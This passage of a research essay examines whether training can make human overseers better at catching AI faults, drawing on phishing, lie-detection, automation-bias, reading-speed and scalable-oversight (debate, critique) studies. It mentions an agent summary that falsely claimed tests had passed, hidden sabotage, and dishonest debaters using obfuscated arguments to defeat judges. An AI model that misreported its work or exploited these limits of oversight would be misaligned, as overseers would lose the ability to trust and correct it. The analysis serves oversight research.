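Companies that sell training report far larger improvements. KnowBe4, which supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health, reported in 2025 that the share of employees who fall for test emails drops from about 33% to 4% after a year of training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) likewise found that successful attacks halved within six months among more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations.

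A fall in clicks over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group that receives the same emails. If the San Diego hospitals had started with the vacation email and ended with the password email, clicks would have fallen by 94% without any training. This could happen without any dishonesty if a security team ran out of good ideas or dropped an email that upset people.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Training made no clear difference. About 10.5% of trained employees clicked on the phishing emails, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones, and adding interactive exercises to the lectures didn't help significantly. Rozema and Davis also measured the difficulty of the emails on a standard scale. Among all participants, 7% clicked on easy emails and 15% on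 hard ones, so a company could halve its click rate by switching to easy emails.

This result is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because only 462 people were in the untrained group. By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 3.5 points, which includes the small benefit found in San Diego. Relative to no training, training also did somewhat better on hard emails than on easy ones, but Rozema and Davis did not count this as a reliable finding.

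Their 2025 poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, reports a more positive result from a randomised trial with about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology company. Interactive training increased the reporting of suspicious emails by 37% compared with no training. In the larger trial, the reporting rate was 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Interactive training may well encourage people to report emails, but the evidence that it makes them harder to fool is weak.

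Comparing people who clicked with people who didn't can make training look harmful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university with 19,341 employees. People who had clicked on one email, and so seen a training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap is because some people are always more likely to click. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Since everyone who clicked saw a page, the study can't fully separate the effect of the page from that of the click. But pages that described how scammers exploit emotion, or that encouraged people to report suspicious emails, largely eliminated the increase.

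Training can also teach a habit that doesn't depend on particular warning signs. A scammer can fix spelling mistakes much more easily than they can disguise a request for a password. In 2017 Matthew Jensen and colleagues reported that people resisted a phishing email better after learning to pause and think about what a message was asking them to do than after learning a list of rules. The researchers called this mindfulness, although it involved no meditation.

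### Learning to spot a lie

People are poor at recognising deception even in other people, so an overseer may struggle to recognise it from the way an AI system writes. *In their own words*, a paper on fraud victims, cites a meta-analysis of 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, judging 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies. This gives a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the overseer in the worked example. If they accused only 5% of honest speakers, they would catch about 7% of liars.

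Training makes people slightly better at detecting deception. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) pooled 30 studies with control groups in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that training raised accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that would raise accuracy from 54% to about 57%. People got better at identifying lies (0.42) and hardly changed at identifying true statements (0.06), so the improvement didn't come from simply calling more statements lies. Courses that taught people to examine the content of a statement worked better than courses on body language or practice with feedback alone. That result is mildly encouraging for people overseeing AI, who usually have only text to judge.

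Lie-detection training seems to be limited mostly by how weak the signs of lying are. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports meta-analyses that compared the signs people associate with lying to the signs that actually accompany it. The two largely matched. People rarely relied on the wrong signs, but the right ones were too weak to separate liars from honest speakers. Two more recent studies fit this explanation. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, older adults learned to recognise the signs they were taught but became no better at detecting lies. *I Told You So!* found that people who knew more of the valid signs were slightly better at recognising true statements, but not lies.

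It may therefore be more useful to change what the overseer can see. *I Told You So!* points to methods of questioning that draw out details an interviewer can check against independent evidence. An overseer can similarly check an agent's summary against its log, however convincing the summary is. This works only if the agent can't alter the log, and it won't help with claims about things the log doesn't record, such as why the agent chose one plan over another.

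### Training against automation bias

An overseer who can't spot deception unaided might get help from another machine, but that brings a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error this bias can cause. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice, as when a developer deletes sound code because an AI reviewer marked it as faulty. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

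Experience only partly protects people against over-trust in machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A mostly reliable AI system would build trust in the same way, with a much longer run of correct answers before its first mistake.

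Courses about AI don't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. Doctors whose recommendations were all sound scored 84.9%, and those who received three faulty ones scored 73.3%. Only half of the second group's recommendations were faulty, so the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The trial didn't include untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

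Aviation researchers have tested training more directly, with mixed results. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission in a simulated flight task, but not errors of omission. A year later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that similar training had no effect on either type of error among professional pilots. Display prompts reminding pilots to verify the automation's information also didn't help.

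Seeing a machine fail during training seems to reduce over-trust more than being told it can fail. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They only told some participants that the aid could be wrong, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information they needed to verify its advice, though not all of it. The experiment was too small to establish how many wrong decisions this would prevent, and overseers might learn to check only for the kinds of failure they had seen.

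Employers can also reduce over-reliance through how they organise the work. According to *Trusting the Tool*, it helps if people make their own decision before they see the machine's. The machine's explanations can make over-reliance worse, unless they make checking its answer easier than doing the task alone. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, scores rose by 7.6 percentage points when the doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each recommendation. The gain is useful, but it came from more machine help, so it doesn't raise the limit on how well people can oversee AI unaided.

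Some experiments may exaggerate automation bias by giving people little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, although the radiologists were badly misled on a familiar task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Making corrections easier might help those people more than training would.

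### The cost of too much suspicion

People also reject good advice from machines. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 71% of medical questions correctly alone and 83% with help from a language model. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor failed to switch to the correct answer 36% of the time. Doctors abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one almost as often, in 35% of such cases.

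Citations made the doctors trust the model more, but didn't make them better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. When the model gave citations, the share of its correct answers they adopted rose from 34% to 77%, and the share of its wrong answers they adopted rose even more, from 8% to 65%.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that people doubted an AI lie detector too much. They asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents were true, with help from a simulated AI system. For some participants, the system was right 89% of the time. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a true statement would be rated more truthful than a lie, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The system scored 0.90 by itself, but people who saw its verdicts scored only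 0.76.

They were especially reluctant to believe accusations. On a 100-point scale, they adjusted the accurate system's "lie" verdicts by an average of 17 points towards "true", but its "true" verdicts by only 3 points towards "lie". They also adjusted "lie" verdicts more when the system was more confident. Avoiding extreme ratings could partly explain this, but they did not adjust "true" verdicts more when the system was more confident. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default, dislike accusing others, and overestimate their own ability to detect lies. An overseer could be similarly slow to believe a monitoring system that accuses a usually helpful agent.

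A course that only makes people distrust machines would add to these errors. Suppose the overseer from the worked example reviews 100 answers from an AI system, 90 of which are right. They correct every fault they catch, but introduce an error whenever they reject a right answer. With a detection rate of 26% and a false alarm rate of 5%, they fix about 2.6 wrong answers and spoil 4.5 right ones, leaving 88 correct. If a course makes them more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so that false alarms rise to 10% and detection to 39%, they fix 3.9 and spoil nine, leaving 85 correct. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if missing a fault does at least three and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. That could easily be true of an agent that might delete a company's records, but probably not of one that suggests wording for emails.

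## How much AI work could even a well-trained person check and understand?

An overseer with perfect judgment could still fail because there was too much to read or because the work was beyond their understanding. The training studies provide little evidence about either limit.

### How fast people read

Reading speed puts a rough upper limit on how much anyone can check closely. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 people and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most reading between 175 and 300.

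People seem to read more slowly when they are looking for mistakes. Brysbaert describes several old tests in which students had to mark the word that spoiled each paragraph, such as "flower" in a story about someone buying shoes at a flower shop. Students read easy paragraphs like this one at about 309 words a minute. On one test with college-level text, they averaged 212 words a minute. On another, they averaged 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. Every paragraph in these tests contained an error, so searching for rare and subtle faults is presumably even slower.

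*So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a 2016 review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, concludes that readers are unlikely to double or triple their speed and still understand a text as well, despite the promises of speed-reading courses. One reason is that the eyes take in only about seven letters at each stop and make about four stops a second. At six characters a word, including the space, that comes to about 280 words a minute. People can skim faster than this, but they understand less.

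A newer experiment leaves somewhat more room for improvement. In *Testing the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Reading*, Schwalm, Radach and Kuperman (2026) had 46 students read at a range of controlled speeds, and comprehension fell noticeably only at 405 words a minute. Many overseers could perhaps read faster than they choose to. But noticing what is wrong with a text or missing from it is harder than following it, and requires time to think. The fastest confirmed speed with comprehension is about 800 words a minute, according to *Does reading speed matter?*, and readers reached it only in a laboratory, where words flashed one after another in the same spot.

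Suppose an overseer reads closely for five hours a day and spends the rest of the time on tests, reports and breaks. They would read about 71,000 words a day at 238 words a minute, or 39,000 at 130 words a minute, the slowest of the error-finding speeds.

The coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected had about 110 actions each. If each action left 100 words in the log, a session would be 11,000 words long, and an overseer could read about four to six sessions a day. The reviewer in the earlier example, who reviewed 50 transcripts a day, must have had much shorter transcripts or skimmed them. If one transcript in 1,000 contains hidden misbehaviour, a reviewer who reads five a day would come across about one real case a year, instead of the 12 expected at 50 a day.

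### Output that grows faster than reading speed

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours of work. If each agent wrote 500 words an hour, which is probably far too low, the full record would be 440 million words. One person reading 71,000 words a day would need about 25 working years to read it.

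Training can't close a gap like that, and growth in AI output could quickly cancel out the gains it does produce. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing. If the work that needs checking grew at the same rate, the benefit of a one-off gain in reviewing speed would last for:

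years = ln(1 + gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

A 10% gain would last 0.095 ÷ 1.526 = 0.062 years, or about three weeks. After that, the overseer would be reading the same share of the work as before the course.

Capacity is only a stand-in for the amount of work that needs checking, since agents may do things nobody has to review. Epoch AI also expects the growth to slow. Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor to open-source AI projects submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024, or about 1.6-fold growth a year. Growth can also be far faster. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by the company's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay. The table shows how long various gains would last at each of these rates.

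| Gain in reviewing speed | Work grows 1.6-fold a year | Work grows 4.6-fold a year | Work doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 days |
| 70% (from 238 to 405 words a minute) | 14 months | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 236% (from 238 to 800 words a minute) | 31 months | 10 months | 8 weeks |

The amount of AI work can't double every month for long, but even at the slowest rate, reading at the highest speed ever confirmed would let an overseer keep up for less than three more years. Hiring more overseers would also help for a while, but Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Those agents could work more hours than all of America's knowledge workers combined.

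### Reading only part of the work

The main weakness in this comparison is that overseers don't have to read everything. If 5% of the pieces of work an AI system produces are faulty, a random sample of 90 has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty piece. That holds whether the system produced a thousand pieces or a million, so sampling can work at any volume as long as faults are reasonably common.

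But a faulty piece in the sample helps only if the overseer recognises it. At the 26% detection rate from the earlier worked example, the overseer would need to read about 350 pieces to have the same 99% chance of catching a fault. The trained overseer, with a 30% detection rate, would need to read about 305.

Sampling works badly for rare, serious faults. If an agent sabotages one piece of work in a million, an overseer who reads 10,000 of them has a 1% chance of even seeing it. If output grows 4.6-fold but still contains only one sabotaged piece, and the overseer reads the same number, the chance drops to about 0.2%. The overseer can improve these odds by reading the riskiest work, if they can identify it.

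A summary a tenth as long as the log would let an overseer cover ten times as much work, a far bigger gain than any reading course could offer. But if the amount of work grew 4.6-fold a year, that gain would be gone in 18 months. The overseer would also depend on whoever wrote the summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a summary claiming that all tests had passed when the agent had run none, an error that faster reading would not have revealed.

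### Work beyond the overseer's knowledge

People sometimes can't tell whether an answer is right even when they have plenty of time to check it. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

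The specialists who wrote the GPQA questions earned bonuses when outsiders got them wrong, so the benchmark shows how hard such questions can be but not their typical difficulty. The outsiders' score of 34% corresponds roughly to a sensitivity (d′) of 0.3. An overseer with that sensitivity would catch about 9% of faults if they wrongly flagged 5% of sound work. Training in attention or reasoning wouldn't give outsiders the subject knowledge they lack, such as chemistry. AI models have since overtaken the specialists on these questions, so GPQA is now mostly useful as a record of how little a clever outsider can check with a search engine.

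Newer tests measure whole tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as how long skilled people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

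An overseer who could check such a task only by redoing it would need more than three working days. If the trend continued for another year, checking this way would take about ten times as long. The overseer couldn't safely skip the check, since the model fails half the time on tasks this long.

A long task may consist of many easy steps rather than hard ones, in which case the overseer's problem is again volume. The time estimates are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the doubling time to be reliable but calculated that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62. One difficulty is that even the skilled specialists METR tested, who worked on the problems directly, all failed at some tasks, so somebody had to estimate how long a person would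 take on those.

Measuring people on longer tasks also takes a lot of expert time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Real work may be much harder for AI than these tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. These results give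 some reassurance that people can still follow much of what AI does at work. But they don't reduce the amount of AI work to check, and work that falls short of an employee's standard needs more checking.

### Auditing what people understand

An overseer may approve work without realising that they no longer understand it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose *comprehension audits*, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI-made research must explain it to independent experts.

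The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The work may have involved hundreds of agent runs. They study the code, results and records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. For perhaps 90 minutes, they ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what the experiments showed. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. No single person has to know everything, but someone must be able to answer questions on each important point. The answers must reflect what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it learned afterwards.

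If the team fails, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work until the team can explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release.

The audits are meant to catch a general loss of understanding. If teams couldn't explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one such case. But expert time also limits how many audits can be done. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from the auditors, or 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours from the company's staff.

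Nobody has yet run a pilot of this audit. If a pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. The audit requires thorough knowledge of the design and code, but not an explanation of why a trained model behaves as it does, because the field as a whole often can't give one. A team could therefore pass even if its model had a serious hidden fault.

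Even so, an audit measures something that a test of bias or attention doesn't, and it might show whether heavy use of AI is making overseers worse. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster on average. If overseers lose skills this way, a course would have to make up for the loss before it could raise them above their earlier level.

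### When checking is easier than producing

Comparing reading speed with AI output can be badly misleading when there is a quick way to check a result. For example, it may take a long time to find two large numbers that multiply to give a third, but anyone can check the answer with one multiplication.

The Navier–Stokes solution is a more impressive example because it came with a computer-checked proof. The author writes each step of such a proof in a formal language, and a fairly simple program confirms that it follows from the rules of logic. Nobody has to read the agents' 880,000 hours of work, but mathematicians do have to trust the program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. This proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. A version without that force would be a different theorem, and the program could not determine which one mathematicians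 had wanted to prove.

Most work is harder to specify than a theorem. The billing code that ignored refunds passed its automatic checks because none of them covered refunds. Checking the code against a complete formal description of what a billing system should do might catch the error, but somebody would have to write that description correctly. The overseer would then check the description instead of the code, which would usually mean less reading but could require just as much knowledge.

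The difficulty of checking also depends on the claim. If someone reports that a particular refund leaves the balance unchanged, an overseer can confirm it in a minute. Most approvals depend on the claim that the code contains no faults, which is much harder to confirm because the overseer has to rule out problems nobody has mentioned.

In many fields, people can't check work by running a test. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that programs can check software quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. Long-range plans have no answer to check against, and early mistakes compound with every later step. Splitting such work among several experts may help if each can judge a part of it, but someone still has to judge whether the parts fit together.

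AI has improved fastest where checking is easy, because developers can train models on problems that a computer marks automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Slower progress on such work gives overseers some extra time in the areas that depend most on human judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the results useful. So on this task the researchers could still recognise poor work. But Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. An evaluation with one subtle flaw would be much harder to reject than a plainly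 useless one.

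## What do scalable oversight plans ask of their human judges?

An overseer can check a large piece of work quickly if someone reduces it to a small claim, such as "this refund leaves the bill unchanged". Scalable oversight methods use AI to find such claims, and a person, called the judge, then decides which answer or argument is right. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on will rest on a case where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The judge would have much less to read, but would have to judge the remaining claims correctly.

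### Debate, critique and splitting a task

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum and developers train both systems to win, so the method works only if honesty is the best way to persuade the judge.

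Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of an assistant that recommends holidays. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so Bali wins. The judge only has to see that the reply deals with the objection, not compare everything about the two places. A skilled debater would have raised a stronger objection if there had been one.

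A judge in a debate has to follow arguments they could not have thought of, and check a fact or two at the end. In a toy version of debate, two players argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Only the players can see the photograph, and each may show the judge a single pixel. The honest player gets the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller areas of the picture, until one pixel exposes the lie. Irving and Askell report that honest players won most of their informal games.

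In AI critique, a simpler method, one model lists faults in another model's work and the judge decides which are real. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. A good critic could have told participants in the coding experiment where to look for the hidden defects. But the judge still has to recognise invented faults, and gets no help with real ones that the critic misses or hides.

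A third approach is to split the task. In one version, called iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer, then combines the answers. The person has to choose questions that cover everything important and notice when the answers don't fit together.

Another version divides the work among experts, each of whom judges only their own field. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. Most of the replies only rule an option out, but those are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right:

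accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Here K is the number of options, and q is how often the system avoided the option the specialist ruled out. With four options and a q of 90%, the system's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. To estimate this accuracy as precisely as they could with full answers, the researchers would need almost four times as many of these replies.

The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If they fail to recognise the correct option in their own field one time in ten, but make no other errors, the estimate falls from 70% to 64%. The formula measures only a system's overall accuracy, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular diagnosis is right.

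### The case for studying judges

Irving and Askell argue that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. Debaters can win by pointing out a bias to a judge who is willing to give it up, or by confirming it for a judge who likes having it confirmed. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and note that the threshold could differ widely between questions. If they are right, a small gain from training could make a large difference for people just below the threshold and very little for everyone else.

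Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges", much as the Good Judgment Project had done with superforecasters. This would depend on whether good judges can be identified, whether their skill carries over to new subjects, and whether practice, debiasing or argument mapping improves it. Recruiting enough judges could also be difficult. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people, and to find 10,000 judges in the top 2%, an employer would have to test half a million people.

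Some later plans still depend on good judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's short version includes "good human input" among the requirements, along with a solution to a problem that human debates exposed in 2020.

### When arguments are too tangled to judge

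The early debates used people in place of AI systems, which weren't yet good enough at arguing. In one informal debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. When Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in a second debate, everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. This is very little evidence, but the improvement came from changing the rules, not from training the judge.

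Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports more systematic tests with human judges and debaters. One trick debaters used was to include an ambiguous word and settle on its meaning only after hearing the other side's objection. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent that doesn't yet know which meaning will be convenient.

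They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false without knowing which step fails. If they challenge a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge will examine a sound one and side with the dishonest debater. A more careful judge wouldn't help, because they would correctly find the step sound.

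Theorists have since proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain conditions. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, said that nobody had tested this form of debate empirically and called for experiments with people. It also noted that more recent human debate experiments had left out cross-examination.

Other early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. The same year, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI model did better than people or the model working alone. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues studied debates in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. They found that debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which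 is wrong half the time.

Consultancy is easy to beat because half the time the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer. In ordinary use, an AI system gives its best answer, which is often right. A useful oversight method should therefore also beat *open consultancy*, in which the judge sees the model's own answer and the reasons for it.

### Two attempts to improve on the model's own answer

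*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared two simple kinds of help with open consultancy. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded a first guess, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

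People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The published figures imply that, out of every hundred questions, people corrected about nine of the model's mistakes but gave wrong answers to about 13 questions it had answered correctly. Seeing both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% without them). It did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though this was an exploratory finding. The method resembles the debiasing technique of considering the opposite, except that judges are given the opposing case and don't have to remember to think of it.

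People gave the right answer despite the model's wrong one in 72 conversations. In 20 of those, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken. General reasoning ability made little difference. Accuracy correlated at 0.25 with scores on a numeracy test and had no significant correlation with scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

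In the second study, judges had much more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4.

| Group | People | Average accuracy | Spread between individuals |
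|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer and web search | 53* | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer, web search and suggested questions | 53* | 73% | 6 points |
| Web search only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

*Approximate: half of the 106 participants.

The suggested questions didn't help, and they slightly lowered accuracy among the first 67 participants. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

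More worryingly, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it. In one Lojban question, both translations began with the same words for "At the funeral, I". Looking those words up would show that the AI had understood them correctly, but couldn't help anyone choose between the translations. A course could teach judges to ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the answer were wrong.

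Two of the ten people who worked without the AI's answer scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw it, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are far too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers recruited them separately from the 106. But if seeing the AI's answer pulls everyone towards the same score, it could cancel out the advantage of selecting or training good judges.

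Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the encouraging results from Bowman and colleagues. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The pattern didn't appear on the reading questions. The results on factual questions suggest that people did well by answering when they already knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model, and that cross-examining it contributed little. That strategy would stop working once the model could correctly answer every question that people could answer themselves. But people ask more about questions they find difficult, so the pattern doesn't show that cross-examination was useless.

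### Human judges in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with much stronger models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments collected 507 judgements about ten little-known developments in science and technology from people without expertise in those subjects. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

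| What judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One expert arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 51% | 58% |
| Debate, with a group's majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human judgement, and the rise in accuracy from 41% to 58% is statistically significant. But the judges started out worse than guessing, so a debate that only confused them into choosing at random would still have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, so their true accuracy after the debate could plausibly be between 47% and 68%. By the same rough calculation, the final gap between debate and the single expert could be due to chance. The results for voting are more convincing, because accuracy ended further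 above 50%.

In one experiment, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate but did not improve further after the judges discussed it with each other (62%). Confidence predicted accuracy better than in the coding experiment. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold, so somebody would need another way to decide the rest.

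Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people, but some AI judges were already accurate without it. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before reading the debates, far more often than people were after reading them. The facts were probably in its training data, which would not be true of a new discovery. Replacing people with AI judges also leaves open who would check those judges.

### When people and AI do better together

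Jain and colleagues argue that combining people and AI systems should in principle produce better supervision than either alone, because they have different strengths. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues tested the general idea by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues, the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. They were less accurate on decisions but did better on tasks that involved creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear average effect in either direction.

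Combining people with an AI usually beat either alone when the people were more accurate on their own, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Later results mostly fit this pattern, including both studies by Recchia and colleagues, the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, and the combination rules that Shi and colleagues tried.

As AI improves, human judges will more often be less accurate than the AI they oversee. They can still be useful, because catching one serious mistake can be worth several false alarms. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people's changes would have been worthwhile if a missed mistake did at least one and a half times as much harm as a rejected right answer. But the mistakes people had to catch in these experiments were ordinary ones, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would catch a model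 that was trying to mislead them.

### Would slightly better judges make a difference?

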